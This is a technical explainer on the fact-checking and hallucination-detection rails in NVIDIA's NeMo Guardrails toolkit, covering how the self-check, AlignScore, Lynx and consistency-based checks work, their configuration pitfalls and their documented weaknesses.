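# Fact-checking and hallucination detection rails in NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails

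## What the rails check and when they run

NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's open-source toolkit for placing checks, called rails, around a large language model. Chatbot developers use rails to control what reaches the model and what reaches the user. NVIDIA released the toolkit on 25 April 2023, the date of SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia open-sources software to add guardrails to AI chatbots* (2023). In *Right on Track*, NVIDIA's announcement, Cohen wrote that the toolkit's purpose was to keep applications accurate, appropriate, on topic and secure. The newest version, 0.25.0, came out on 19 November 2026. The package had about 479,000 downloads, including automated builds, in the thirty days to early December, according to pepy.tech's statistics page *nemoguardrails*.

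Most of the toolkit's rails check for problems other than factual errors, such as abusive messages, leaked personal data or attempts to talk the model out of its instructions. A smaller group checks for unsupported or invented statements in the model's answers. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) described two of these in the toolkit's first year, a fact-checking rail for answers based on documents and a hallucination rail for questions with no documents behind them. Both prompt a language model to judge an answer. The toolkit has since gained connections to models that outside groups trained for this kind of judgement, including AlignScore and Patronus AI's Lynx. Rebedea and colleagues meant the toolkit's rails to supplement the behaviour that training builds into a model, and they advised developers not to rely on the toolkit alone where possible.

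### From question to answer

The toolkit works as a proxy, so the user's message and the model's answer both pass through it. For example, a customer might ask a shop's assistant how long they have to return an unopened kettle. The assistant answers from the shop's own policy pages using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages from a document collection and the model answers from them.

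The input rails check the customer's message before the model answers. A typical input rail prompts a language model to check whether the message breaks the shop's rules, and if it does, the customer receives a refusal.

After the kettle question passes, the toolkit works out what kind of question it is. NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check* describes the steps. The toolkit searches the developer's example messages for similar ones, and a language model uses them to produce a short label, such as "user ask about returns". If the developer has written a flow for that label, the flow determines what happens next. Flows, including the rails themselves, are short scripts in Colang, the toolkit's own language. Each one names a situation and lists the steps that follow.

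Retrieval comes next. An action, a Python function that a flow can call, searches the shop's pages. The action stores the passages it finds in `relevant_chunks`, according to NVIDIA's *Built in actions*. This is a context variable, a named slot that holds a value for later steps in the conversation to use. Some retrieval rails then edit the passages, for instance to mask personal data. They write the result back to `relevant_chunks`, according to NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support*, so a later fact check uses the edited text. The toolkit adds the passages to the model's prompt, and the model writes its answer.

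The output rails run after the model has written its answer and before the customer sees it. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the rails check only the final answer, according to NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support*. The customer receives the model's answer if every rail allows it, and a stock message if any rail blocks it.

### Grounded, true and consistent

Suppose `relevant_chunks` contains the passage "Customers may return unopened items within 30 days." If the model answers "30 days", the answer is grounded, meaning that the evidence supports it. The answer "60 days" is not grounded, because it contradicts the evidence. The answer "30 days, with free return shipping" is not grounded either, because the passage supports only the 30 days, even though it doesn't rule out free shipping.

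The toolkit's fact-checking prompt tests whether the passages entail the answer, meaning that the answer must be true if the passages are. "60 days" and the free shipping both fail that test. The Lynx criteria in NVIDIA's *Patronus Lynx Integration* distinguish the two errors, requiring both that an answer add no information to the passages and that it not contradict them.

The shop may in fact pay for return shipping, but groundedness depends only on whether the passage supports the answer. If the shop cut its return period from 30 days to 14 last month and nobody updated the policy page, the answer "30 days" would be grounded but false. If the model answered "14 days", a fact-checking rail that was working correctly would block that true answer because the passage doesn't support it.

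NVIDIA's wording makes this easy to overlook. *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* describes a response with the top score of 1.0 as accurate, and one that gets a "yes" from the judging model as factually correct. Yet the example prompt on the same page tells the judging model to use only the evidence, not outside knowledge. So "30 days" should score 1.0 when the evidence is the outdated policy page, even though it gives the customer the wrong date.

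The hallucination rail checks consistency, which requires more than one answer, so it has the model answer the same prompt again and compares the results. If the model answers the kettle question with 30 days, then 60, then 90, it is probably guessing. Rebedea and colleagues built the rail on the expectation that repeated attempts at an invented statement will tend to disagree. However, a model can also make the same mistake every time. If it answers "60 days" three times, the answers are consistent but ungrounded and false. The rail would probably miss the outdated policy too, because every attempt uses the same prompt, which contains the old passage, and the answers will tend to agree on 30 days.

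Someone reading a configuration file can't tell which comparison a rail makes from the word "hallucination" in its name. The flow `self check hallucination` compares an answer with other answers, while `patronus lynx check output hallucination` compares it with documents.

### What turns each rail on

A developer adds a rail by listing the name of its flow in the input, output or retrieval section of `config.yml`, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog*. Some rails run only if the developer also sets a context variable.

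| Rail | Compares the answer with | What turns it on | If the answer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| `self check facts` | Retrieved passages | Listing the flow and setting `check_facts` to True | A refusal replaces the answer |
| `alignscore check facts` | Retrieved passages | Listing the flow and setting `check_facts` to True, with an AlignScore server running | A refusal replaces the answer |
| `patronus lynx check output hallucination` | Retrieved passages | Listing the flow, with a Lynx model and its prompt configured | "I don't know the answer to that" replaces the answer |
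| `self check hallucination`, blocking mode | Two further answers from the same model | Listing the flow and setting `check_hallucination` to True | "I don't know the answer to that" replaces the answer |
| Hallucination rail, warning mode | Two further answers from the same model | Setting `hallucination_warning` to True; guides differ on which flow to list | The user gets the answer and a warning |

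The `self check facts` flow checks an answer only if `check_facts` is True. If a developer lists the flow but forgets to set the variable, every answer reaches the customer unchecked, including "60 days", and the flow raises no error. If the developer forgets the prompt, the toolkit raises an exception as soon as it loads the configuration. The sample configuration in NVIDIA's README for the project lists both `self check facts` and `self check hallucination`, but a developer who copies those lines without setting either rail's variable gets neither check. NVIDIA's *AlignScore Integration* gives the same flow logic and variable for AlignScore.

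The flow also resets `check_facts` to False each time it runs, so it must be set to True again for each answer that needs checking. NVIDIA presents this as a way to run the check for important questions and skip it for chitchat. For the shop, the developer would write a flow for questions about returns that sets `check_facts` to True and then requests the answer.

That design makes the fact check depend on the labelling step earlier in the turn. If the toolkit labels the kettle question as small talk, the returns flow never starts, the variable stays False and the toolkit sends the answer unchecked. Developers who bring their own retrieval code can avoid this with a flow from NVIDIA's documentation that matches any user message, fetches an answer and sets the variable before delivering the answer.

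The documented Lynx flow has no such condition, so it calls Lynx for every answer that reaches it and blocks the answer if the result is a hallucination. A developer cannot switch the check off by forgetting something, which seems the better default for a shop quoting its own return policy. However, the flow calls a second model even for a simple greeting.

### Blocking, warning and missing verdicts

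The hallucination rail is the only check in the table with two documented modes. Blocking mode replaces an answer that fails the check with the stock message that the assistant does not know. Warning mode keeps the answer and adds a message such as "The previous answer is prone to hallucination and may not be accurate." The choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. A customer who reads "60 days" with a warning may still act on it, while one who reads that the assistant does not know will probably ask a person.

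Guides differ on how to turn on warning mode. NVIDIA's instructions are to list only `self check hallucination` and set `hallucination_warning` to True. Mintlify's *Hallucination detection*, a third-party guide from before version 0.24, has a separate flow called `hallucination warning`, which the developer must also list. In that guide, the flow starts only after the assistant has spoken, so the customer already has the answer while the check runs. A developer would do well to provoke a disagreement and see whether the warning appears.

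The fact-checking self-check and the Lynx check fail closed, meaning the toolkit blocks the answer if the check gives no verdict. The self-check can reach its token limit, the cap on how much text the judging model may produce, before it gives a yes or a no. This happens mostly with reasoning models, which can use all of it on their reasoning. The toolkit then assigns a score of 0.0. If it finds no verdict in Lynx's output, it counts the answer as a hallucination. In the version that Mintlify documents, the hallucination rail instead reported no hallucination when the original prompt was missing or the model could not produce several answers at once.

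### What changed in version 0.24

Until version 0.24, each action returned its result in its own form. The fact-checking action returned a number between 0 and 1, and the flow blocked anything below 0.5. The hallucination action returned True for a bad answer, but the general output self-check, which looks for harmful content, returned True for a good one. A developer writing a custom flow had to know which convention each action used.

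Version 0.24.0 replaced these with a single result type, `RailOutcome`, which carries one of three decisions: allow the text, block it or transform it. NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes* now places any threshold inside the action, while the flow checks only the decision and chooses what the user sees. NVIDIA's *Rail Manifest Reference* requires this of every built-in rail. The hallucination action in NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.hallucination.actions* now returns a blocking outcome when it detects a hallucination and an allowing outcome otherwise.

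Custom flows that compare the fact-checking result with 0.5 therefore need rewriting. The `check_facts`, `check_hallucination` and `hallucination_warning` switches seem to remain, since they are not in the long list of breaking changes for 0.24.0 in NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. Both conventions will stay in use for a while, because more than half of the past quarter's downloads were of versions older than 0.24, according to pepy.tech.

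The toolkit also has two engines, and the choice between them affects these rails more than most. LLMRails runs Colang flows in full. IORails is built for speed and calls each rail's action directly, without Colang, using only the user's message and the model's answer. It does not supply `relevant_chunks` or keep the prompt behind the last answer, which the hallucination rail needs to send to the model again. By NVIDIA's count, IORails can run 28 of the 35 built-in output flows. The other seven include every flow in the table above and document checks from AutoAlign, Fiddler and Patronus AI.

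By default, the toolkit switches to LLMRails for such a configuration and logs the reason, so the checks remain available. If the developer has required IORails, the toolkit raises an error at startup instead. In 0.24.0, NVIDIA made output rails on IORails fail closed when an action breaks during streaming, but this change does not apply to the fact-checking and hallucination rails because they do not run on IORails.

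## Checking an answer against the retrieved documents

The toolkit has three main ways to check whether the evidence supports an answer. The self-check for facts puts the evidence and the answer into a prompt and has a general-purpose language model reply yes or no. AlignScore is a much smaller model that scores each sentence of the answer. Lynx is a language model that Patronus AI trained to write out its reasoning and then pass or fail the answer.

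### The self-check for facts

When `check_facts` is True, the flow calls an action that fills in a prompt template with the evidence and the assistant's answer, which the template labels the hypothesis. In NVIDIA's example wording, the judging model must decide whether the hypothesis is "grounded and entailed to the evidence" and reply yes or no. The judge is normally the application's main model, so the model that wrote "60 days" also judges it. The action uses the lowest temperature that the configuration allows, which reduces the randomness in the model's choice of words and makes the verdict more repeatable.

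The template has no slot for the customer's question. Suppose the evidence also mentions the kettle's two-year guarantee, and the assistant answers the question about returns with "Two years." The judging model receives only the evidence and that answer, so it could easily reply yes. "You have two years to return the kettle" would give it enough information to reply no. A shop that relies on this check therefore has good reason to make its assistant answer in full sentences.

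The action turns "yes" into 1.0 and "no" into 0.0, and the flow blocks any answer that scores below 0.5. NVIDIA uses a number only to match the form of AlignScore's results, and the number does not measure confidence. An answer that the judge barely accepted gets the same 1.0 as a word-for-word quotation, and moving the threshold to 0.3 or 0.9 would change nothing. One of the toolkit's example configurations, which Mintlify's *Retrieval Rails* reproduces, blocks answers below 0.4 and adds a warning to those between 0.4 and 0.6. That warning would never appear with the self-check, because its scores are always 0.0 or 1.0.

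The single verdict also covers the whole answer. If one of five sentences about returns is wrong, the judging model has to detect the error and reject all five. NVIDIA warns that the check depends strongly on how well the model follows the prompt, and suggests AlignScore or Lynx for models that follow it unreliably.

### When the judging model runs out of tokens

The older code that Mintlify quotes limited the judging model to three tokens (words or pieces of words). That is enough for "yes" or "no", but a reasoning model would use all three before giving its verdict, and the toolkit would receive an empty reply.

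The changelog in *github NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails v0.22.0* lists a fix to "unblock reasoning models" in the self-checks. The default limit is now 1,024 tokens. For reasoning models, NVIDIA advises setting a limit that leaves room for both the reasoning and the verdict, and its example for another self-check allows 2,048 tokens.

Without a special rule, an empty reply would count as a pass. In the quoted code, the fact check reuses the function that interprets replies in the toolkit's harmful-content checks, where "yes" means the text is harmful. In the fact-checking prompt, "yes" is the good result, so the action reverses what the function returns. The function treats an empty reply as harmful, which is cautious for a harmful-content check, but the reversal would turn that into a score of 1.0. NVIDIA's rule overrides this by giving an empty reply a score of 0.0, so the check fails closed.

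Failing closed in this way also blocks correct answers, so a customer whose assistant correctly wrote "30 days" gets the same refusal as one whose assistant wrote "60 days". The toolkit logs a warning, and a developer who sees refusals jump after switching to a reasoning model should check the log for it before rewriting the prompt.

### When there is no evidence

If `relevant_chunks` is empty, by contrast, the check always allows the response, according to Mintlify's *Fact checking*. In the code Mintlify quotes, the action returns True without calling a model when there is no evidence. Python treats True as 1, so the answer clears the threshold. NVIDIA's guide to the check doesn't cover this case, so developers on newer versions should test it.

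This gap is serious because, if the shop's search finds no passages, the assistant has to answer the kettle question from what it learned in training and may well invent a return period. The check would then let "60 days" through when the customer most needed the check. Testing for missing passages before the model answers fixes this. Mintlify gives a flow that does so, which tells the user that no information is available and then stops.

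### How AlignScore scores an answer

Zha and colleagues introduced AlignScore in 2023. It uses RoBERTa, a language model that classifies text instead of writing it. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes how AlignScore works and where it fails.

Its training data came from seven kinds of task: natural language inference (deciding whether one text entails or contradicts another), question answering, fact verification, paraphrase, semantic similarity, information retrieval and summarization. Zha and colleagues converted every example into a context, a claim and a label for how well the two align. They took up to 500,000 examples from each dataset, for a total of 4.7 million.

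Some of the conversions introduced errors. Question-answering datasets usually contain only correct answers, so Zha and colleagues used another model to generate wrong ones. Wang and colleagues found that many of these supposedly wrong answers were similar or identical to the correct ones, which taught AlignScore to reject true claims. They cleaned the data, kept about a tenth of it, and trained a different base model on it. The resulting model did better than AlignScore on average.

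To check an answer, AlignScore splits the evidence into chunks of about 350 tokens and the answer into sentences. It then estimates, for every pairing of a sentence with a chunk, the probability that the two align. Each sentence keeps its highest score, and the final score is the average over the sentences. For an answer with n sentences:

score = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ a(chunk j, sentence i)

Here, a is the alignment probability for one pairing, maxⱼ picks the best chunk for sentence i, and the sum runs over all the sentences.

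Taking the best chunk lets AlignScore handle evidence of any length, but a sentence that combines facts from two distant passages may score badly because neither chunk supports all of it. A contradiction elsewhere in the evidence also does not lower the score. If the shop's search returns both an old page with 30 days and a new page with 14, either answer can score well because one of the chunks supports it.

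Averaging the sentence scores is a bigger problem. Suppose an answer has four sentences, and AlignScore gives three of them 0.95 and a false one 0.10. The average is 0.74, so the answer passes a threshold of 0.7. A false sentence is more likely to pass in a longer answer, since each extra supported sentence raises the average.

### Which threshold ships

NVIDIA's *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance* reports the best average accuracy at a threshold of 0.7, but the toolkit's default in versions before 0.24 is 0.5. According to NVIDIA's AlignScore guide, the flow is the same as the self-check's, which blocks below 0.5, and NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.factchecking.align_score.actions* also gives 0.5 for the AlignScore action. Developers on later versions can look for the threshold in the action.

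The threshold made no practical difference for the self-check, but for AlignScore it determines which answers get through. Suppose the answer is "You have 30 days to return an unopened kettle. Return shipping is free." If the first sentence scores 0.95 and the second 0.10, the average is 0.525. A threshold of 0.7 would block this answer, while 0.5 would let it through even though half of its sentences are unsupported. Under the example configuration with two cut-offs, the customer would get the answer with a warning. A shop would be better off with 0.7, or with a custom action that uses the lowest sentence score instead of the average.

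Adjusting the threshold can't fix errors in the sentence scores. Wang and colleagues gave AlignScore a passage in which Napoleon marries the Archduchess Marie Louise, and a claim that misspelled her name as "Mari Louze" scored 0.97. With a passage putting the Blue Ridge Mountains at "about 2,000 ft", a claim of "2,000 ft" scored 0.98, but the same claim written as "2000 ft" scored 0.02. On a larger set of altered claims, AlignScore did much worse with names (64.3) than with numbers (86.4), on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A shop whose policies consist mostly of numbers may therefore be less affected, though a harmless difference in formatting could still block a correct answer.

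### Running the AlignScore server

AlignScore needs its own server, and if that server doesn't respond, the fact-checking action can accept an answer without checking it. In the code that Mintlify quotes, the action falls back to the self-check when a request fails, provided the developer has turned on `fallback_to_self_check`. Otherwise it returns 1.0, with the comment "Assume OK if we can't verify". NVIDIA's sample configuration omits this setting, so developers who copy the sample should add it.

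The same guide's sample configuration sends requests to the large AlignScore model, but its sample command starts a server with only the base model. A developer who copies both will probably get failed requests, and with the fallback off, every answer would then pass the check.

### How Patronus AI trained Lynx

Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) set out in *Lynx* to build an open model that could judge whether an answer is grounded in the retrieved documents as well as the best commercial models could. They started from two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The larger version did better than the smaller one in the experiments in *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025).

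Lynx was trained on 2,400 examples, far fewer than AlignScore. Ravi and colleagues drew 600 each from four datasets: DROP, which tests reasoning over paragraphs; CovidQA and PubMedQA, which cover medical research; and RAGTruth, a collection of model answers with hallucinations marked. In half of the examples, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, subtly change the correct answer so that it still looked valid but no longer matched the document. Replacing "30 days" with "60 days" would be one such change. GPT-4o then wrote an explanation for each label, and Lynx learned to produce both the explanation and the verdict.

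The prompt for Lynx contains the question, the document and the answer, with a note that the question does not count as background information. Including the question should help with the "Two years" answer. Ravi and colleagues define a hallucination as an answer that the document does not support "when contextualized by the question", and a guarantee period does not support a claim about returns.

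NVIDIA's conditions for a pass rule out additions and contradictions, and also require the evidence to contain the information in the answer. This last condition overlaps almost completely with the rule against additions, and the prompt in the Lynx paper omits it. None of the conditions requires the passages to be relevant to the question. Ravi and colleagues count an answer as faithful if it agrees with an irrelevant document, even when it gets the question wrong. Suppose a customer wants to return a kettle, but the shop's search finds only the guarantee page. If the assistant replies "The kettle has a two-year guarantee", Lynx should pass the reply, although it doesn't help the customer.

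### Reading Lynx's verdict

Lynx writes its reasoning as bullet points and then gives a score of PASS or FAIL, and the toolkit extracts both. The documented flow stores the reasoning in a variable but never uses it. A developer could log it or use it to ask the model for a corrected answer. If the model invents an offer of free shipping, for example, the reasoning should identify the offer as the problem, while the self-check returns only a 0.0 and AlignScore only an average.

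The verdict comes last, so a reply that stops early has no verdict, and the rail fails closed by blocking the answer. This default also protects a developer who connects an unsuitable model. When Ravi and colleagues tried an older Llama 2 model without extra training, it did not follow the requested format. With such a model, the shop's assistant would refuse nearly every question, and the developer would notice quickly, whereas if the default let answers through, the problem could go unnoticed for months.

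Patronus AI gives the 70B model a maximum length of 8,000 tokens, which has to hold the instructions, question, evidence, answer and reasoning. A few paragraphs of return policy fit easily, but a long contract may not. Patronus AI's *Lynx v2.0 is an 8B State-of-the-Art RAG hallucination detection model* describes a later version trained on long documents and lists a limit of 128,000 tokens for the company's small hosted model. NVIDIA's setup instructions still use the original models. Ravi and colleagues note that their question-and-answer data was mostly in English, so shops that serve customers in other languages or use the assistant to summarize documents should test Lynx on their own material first.

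Researchers still use AlignScore and Lynx. *From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026) includes the large AlignScore model and an 8B Lynx among the detectors in its experiments. *HalluGuard* (2025) describes alternatives such as IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3, which gives a yes-or-no answer with optional reasoning, and MiniCheck, a lighter fact-checking model.

### Hosted checks

Several companies run similar checks as paid services, which saves the developer from running a model but sends the shop's data to an outside company. The Patronus API can apply several evaluators to one answer, including Lynx and a test of whether the answer is relevant to the question. According to NVIDIA's *Patronus Evaluate API Integration*, the developer chooses whether all of them must pass or only one. With the looser setting, "60 days" could get through because it is relevant, even if Lynx had failed it. The rail uses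 only each evaluator's pass or fail result, not its score. If Patronus's server has an error, the rail blocks the answer, according to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.patronusai.actions*. The flow printed in the integration guide lacks the `stop` line that ends the Lynx flow, so a developer may want to test that a rejected answer doesn't reach the customer after the refusal. AutoAlign offers both a groundedness check and a separate fact check, whose example configuration searches Google and compares the answer with web pages, so a developer needs to be sure which one is running. Fiddler's check is a flow named `fiddler bot faithfulness`. NVIDIA's *Third-Party APIs* explains how to connect it but not how it scores an answer.

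### The return-policy answers under each check

The table shows the expected result of each check on four answers to the kettle question when the evidence is "Customers may return unopened items within 30 days." These results are inferred from how the checks work, not from tests.

| Answer | Self-check | AlignScore, threshold 0.5 | Lynx |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You have 30 days to return it." | Allows | Allows | Allows |
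| "You have 60 days to return it." | Blocks | Probably blocks | Blocks |
| "You have 30 days to return it. Return shipping is free." | Blocks, if the judge notices the second sentence | Probably allows | Blocks |
| "You have 14 days to return it." (true, but the policy page is out of date) | Blocks | Probably blocks | Blocks |

The 60-day answer is the easiest error to catch because it directly contradicts a short passage and Lynx was trained on many examples with similar changes. AlignScore has only one sentence to score, so there are no sentence scores to average, and the result depends on how well it handles the number.

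The claim about free shipping shows more clearly how the checks differ. Lynx's prompt explicitly rules out new information, while the self-check's prompt does so only through the word "entailed". A weaker model may read that word loosely because nothing in the passage contradicts free shipping. AlignScore's verdict could depend on punctuation because it averages the scores of separate sentences. If the assistant wrote "You have 30 days to return it, with free return shipping", AlignScore would give the whole claim one score, and no separate, well-supported sentence would raise the average.

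### Errors in the evidence

All three checks should reject the 14-day answer even though it is true, because their only source is the outdated passage. Ravi and colleagues deliberately left truthfulness out of Lynx's task, partly because a company's documents may conflict with outside sources. They list conflicting or false source documents as an unsolved problem. AutoAlign's web search could in principle catch an outdated page, but only if it finds the new policy online.

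Retrieval can also fail when every document is correct. Suppose the policy page correctly gives a 30-day return period, but the search returns the shop's delivery page instead. If the assistant answers "30 days", perhaps because the customer mentioned it earlier, the checks should block this true answer because the delivery page doesn't support it. A wrong answer can also pass. If the shop gives loyalty members 60 days and the search returns only that passage, the checks may accept "60 days" as an answer to an ordinary customer, particularly if the passage doesn't make clear that the offer is for members.

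A stricter threshold or a better judging model would not help in either case. Developers can log the retrieved passages next to each blocked answer to see whether the assistant invented something or the search missed the right page.

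## Checking an answer against other answers from the same model

Some questions have no document to check the answer against. If a customer asks the shop's assistant how hot the water should be for green tea, no policy page covers it, so the model answers from what it learned in training. NVIDIA offers the hallucination rail for such questions because the rail doesn't need a supporting document.

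### How the rail works

Suppose the assistant answers "Use water at about 80°C." If `check_hallucination` is True, the action sends the model the same prompt again and asks for two more answers at a sampling temperature of 1.0. Rebedea and colleagues chose a high sampling temperature because the check depends on variation between the answers.

The action then joins the two extra answers into one paragraph, according to the code that Mintlify quotes, and puts it into a second prompt as the context, with the original answer as the hypothesis. Under NVIDIA's example wording, the judging model must decide whether the hypothesis is "in agreement with the context below", without using outside knowledge, and reply yes or no. If the reply is no, the rail treats the original answer as a hallucination and either blocks it or adds a warning, depending on the rail's mode.

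The original answer should pass if the extra answers also give 80°C and fail if they give 60°C and 95°C. Like the fact-checking template, the template for this check has no slot for the customer's question. The judge may therefore return "no" when all three answers give 80°C but recommend different steeping times, even if the customer asked only about temperature.

### The method behind it

NVIDIA describes the rail as a "slight variation" of SelfCheckGPT, a method from the University of Cambridge. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) starts from the same expectation as the rail, that a model's inventions will vary between attempts. It gives the example of a sentence that begins "Lionel Messi is a". Messi's name probably appears many times in a model's training data, so "footballer" is a very likely next word. After "John Smith is a", many words are about equally likely, so repeated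 attempts will tend to differ.

"SelfCheckGPT" tested this on 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, that GPT-3 had written. Annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand and found that 27% were accurate, 33% had minor inaccuracies and 40% had major ones. GPT-3 then wrote 20 more passages on each subject at a temperature of 1.0.

Manakul and colleagues compared five ways of measuring agreement. In the most accurate, a language model judges whether each extra passage supports each sentence of the original. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average over the N extra passages:

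score(sentence i) = (1/N) × Σₙ x(passage n, sentence i)

A sentence that 15 of the 20 passages support would score 0.25, and higher scores suggest a hallucination.

They measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking of the sentences scores 100, and a random one scores roughly the percentage of sentences of the kind being sought. The method scored 93.4 for finding inaccurate sentences, but random ranking scored 73.0 because almost three quarters of the sentences were inaccurate. For finding accurate sentences, the method scored 67.1, against 27.0 for random ranking. The best results from GPT-3's own word probabilities were 87.5 for inaccurate sentences and 54.0 for accurate ones.

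With ChatGPT as the judge, using four samples instead of 20 only slightly lowered the correlation between the scores for whole passages and the human labels, from 78.3 (out of 100) to 76.5. When GPT-3 judged its own passages with four samples, the correlation was 73.1. Documents helped more than extra samples did, as the correlation rose to 85.9 when Manakul and colleagues replaced the samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. This is a reason for a shop with a relevant policy page to check the answer against that page.

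### What NVIDIA changed

The passages in that test averaged eight sentences, so checking each sentence against 20 samples took about 160 verdicts per passage. NVIDIA's rail uses two samples and one verdict on the whole answer. This takes far less computation, but as with the self-check for facts, the judging model can miss one invented sentence in a long answer. The rail also doesn't identify the doubtful sentence or produce a score that a developer could set a threshold on.

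Manakul and colleagues got a good result with four samples, but they checked every sentence against each sample separately, so their result doesn't show that two are enough for NVIDIA's version. This difference in method matters most when the two extra answers contradict each other. Suppose the original answer is 80°C and the extra answers are 80°C and 100°C. SelfCheckGPT would give the sentence 0.5, because one extra answer supports it and the other contradicts it. NVIDIA's rail gives the judging model both extra answers in one paragraph, and the example prompt has no rule for contradictions between them, so either verdict would be reasonable. A developer could add a rule, such as replying no if any part of the context disagrees with the original answer.

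### When the model repeats its mistake

The rail depends on the model's errors varying from one answer to the next. Suppose the original answer is wrong, and each of the two extra answers independently repeats the error with probability p. Both repeat it with probability p², exactly one does with probability 2p(1 − p), and neither does with probability (1 − p)².

| Chance that an extra answer repeats the error | Both repeat it | One repeats it | Neither repeats it |
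|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 32% | 64% |

The rail misses an error when both extra answers repeat it, because the judging model finds no disagreement. When only one repeats it, the result depends on how the judging model treats a split. If each extra answer independently has a 20% chance of repeating the error (p = 0.2), the rail would miss 4% of errors if the judging model rejects every split and 36% if it accepts them.

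A strict judge also causes false alarms. If the model gives the right temperature 90% of the time, at least one of the two extra answers will be wrong in 19% of cases, and the judge would then block the original answer even if it was correct.

Drawing more samples only partly helps with repeated errors. At p = 0.9, all 20 extra answers would repeat the error only 12% of the time, so at least one would usually disagree. But SelfCheckGPT's average would still be about 0.1, similar to the score of a true sentence. More samples give a better estimate of how often the model repeats an answer, but they don't show whether the answer is true.

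A developer also cannot find the share of errors the rail misses by squaring the average repeat rate, because p varies between questions. If the model always repeats half of its errors and never repeats the other half, the average is 0.5. Squaring it gives a quarter, but the rail would miss half of the errors.

### How often errors repeat

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that high values of p are common. Much of it uses semantic entropy, a measure based on grouping sampled answers by meaning, which is zero when they all fall into one group. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that the share of hallucinations with zero semantic entropy ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on summaries of financial documents. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), an 8B Llama 3 model produced identical text in all ten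 attempts for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset.

Comparing answers from the same model can miss a mistake that the model repeats. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) describes a model that answered 6 instead of two-thirds when asked for a third divided by a half, because it treated "a third" as 3. The model made the same mistake in further attempts, so the semantic entropy was zero. The paper also reports cases where the original answer was wrong but the samples, drawn at a higher temperature, were right. Semantic entropy misses these errors because the samples agree with one another. NVIDIA's rail should do better on them, since it compares the original answer with the samples.

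Consistency is least useful for errors that a model makes with confidence. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested it on answers to which the models gave a probability of at least 95%. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Consistency scored 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, semantic entropy scored 0.58 in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026). Larger models may make fewer such mistakes than these small ones, but *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents confident errors even on questions where the model demonstrably had the correct knowledge.

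NVIDIA's rail sends the same prompt each time, so it could also miss errors that rewording the question would expose. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) distinguishes errors that change when the question is reworded from errors that persist however it is asked. For the persistent ones, it suggests checking against outside knowledge or filtering the training data.

### Good answers that differ

Disagreement doesn't always mean an answer is wrong. If a customer asks what to give a friend who loves tea, the assistant might suggest a kettle, and the extra answers might be a teapot and a tin of oolong. All three are sensible, but the judging model could easily find that they disagree, and the assistant would then tell the customer it doesn't know.

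For this reason, Mintlify seems mistaken in listing creative and opinion-based responses among the rail's good uses. The rail suits questions with one short, correct answer, and a developer can leave `check_hallucination` off for other questions. NVIDIA's example turns it on for questions about people, where a made-up date or job title has a fair chance of changing between attempts.

### NVIDIA's false-premise test

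Rebedea and colleagues tested the rail in 2023 on 20 questions with false premises, such as "When was the undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico established?" They counted a question as intercepted if the model declined to answer or warned that it might be wrong, or if the rail flagged the answer.

OpenAI's text-davinci-003 intercepted none of the questions by itself and 70% with the rail. The newer gpt-3.5-turbo intercepted 65% by itself. With the rail, it intercepted 95% according to the main text of the paper and 90% according to NVIDIA's documentation, a difference of one question out of 20. The paper's appendix reports a gain of 25%, which matches the lower figure.

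The combined figures partly reflect the models' own caution. gpt-3.5-turbo handled 13 of the 20 questions (65%) unaided, and the rail caught five or six of the remaining seven. For text-davinci-003, the rail caught 14 of 20 (70%), but with so few questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. NVIDIA later added Google's gemini-1.0-pro, whose figure rose from 60% to 80% with the rail.

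Questions with false premises are also an easy test for this method. The model can't have learned the founding date of an undersea city that doesn't exist, so the dates it invents are likely to vary. A common misconception about tea would be harder to catch, because the model may repeat it in every answer.

The larger problem is that the paper's test set contained no answerable questions, so it couldn't measure false alarms. A rail that flagged every answer would have scored 100%. Developers can measure false alarms with the toolkit's evaluation command, which reads a text file of questions. According to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.evaluate.evaluate_hallucination*, the command generates two extra responses for each question and counts how many answers it flags. If developers run it on questions that their assistant reliably answers correctly, every flag is a false alarm.

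### Cleanlab's trustworthiness score

The toolkit also connects to a paid alternative from Cleanlab, which scores how trustworthy a model's response is. The `cleanlab trustworthiness` flow sends the prompt and response to Cleanlab and blocks the response if its score is below a cutoff, which is 0.6 by default according to NVIDIA's *Cleanlab Integration*. A low score can mean that the response is probably wrong, or that the model was right this time but might be wrong if asked again.

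The settings Cleanlab lists include the number of consistency samples and whether to use self-reflection, in which a model assesses the answer. The check doesn't need `relevant_chunks`, so it can score the green tea answer. If the prompt contains retrieved passages, the score can reflect them.

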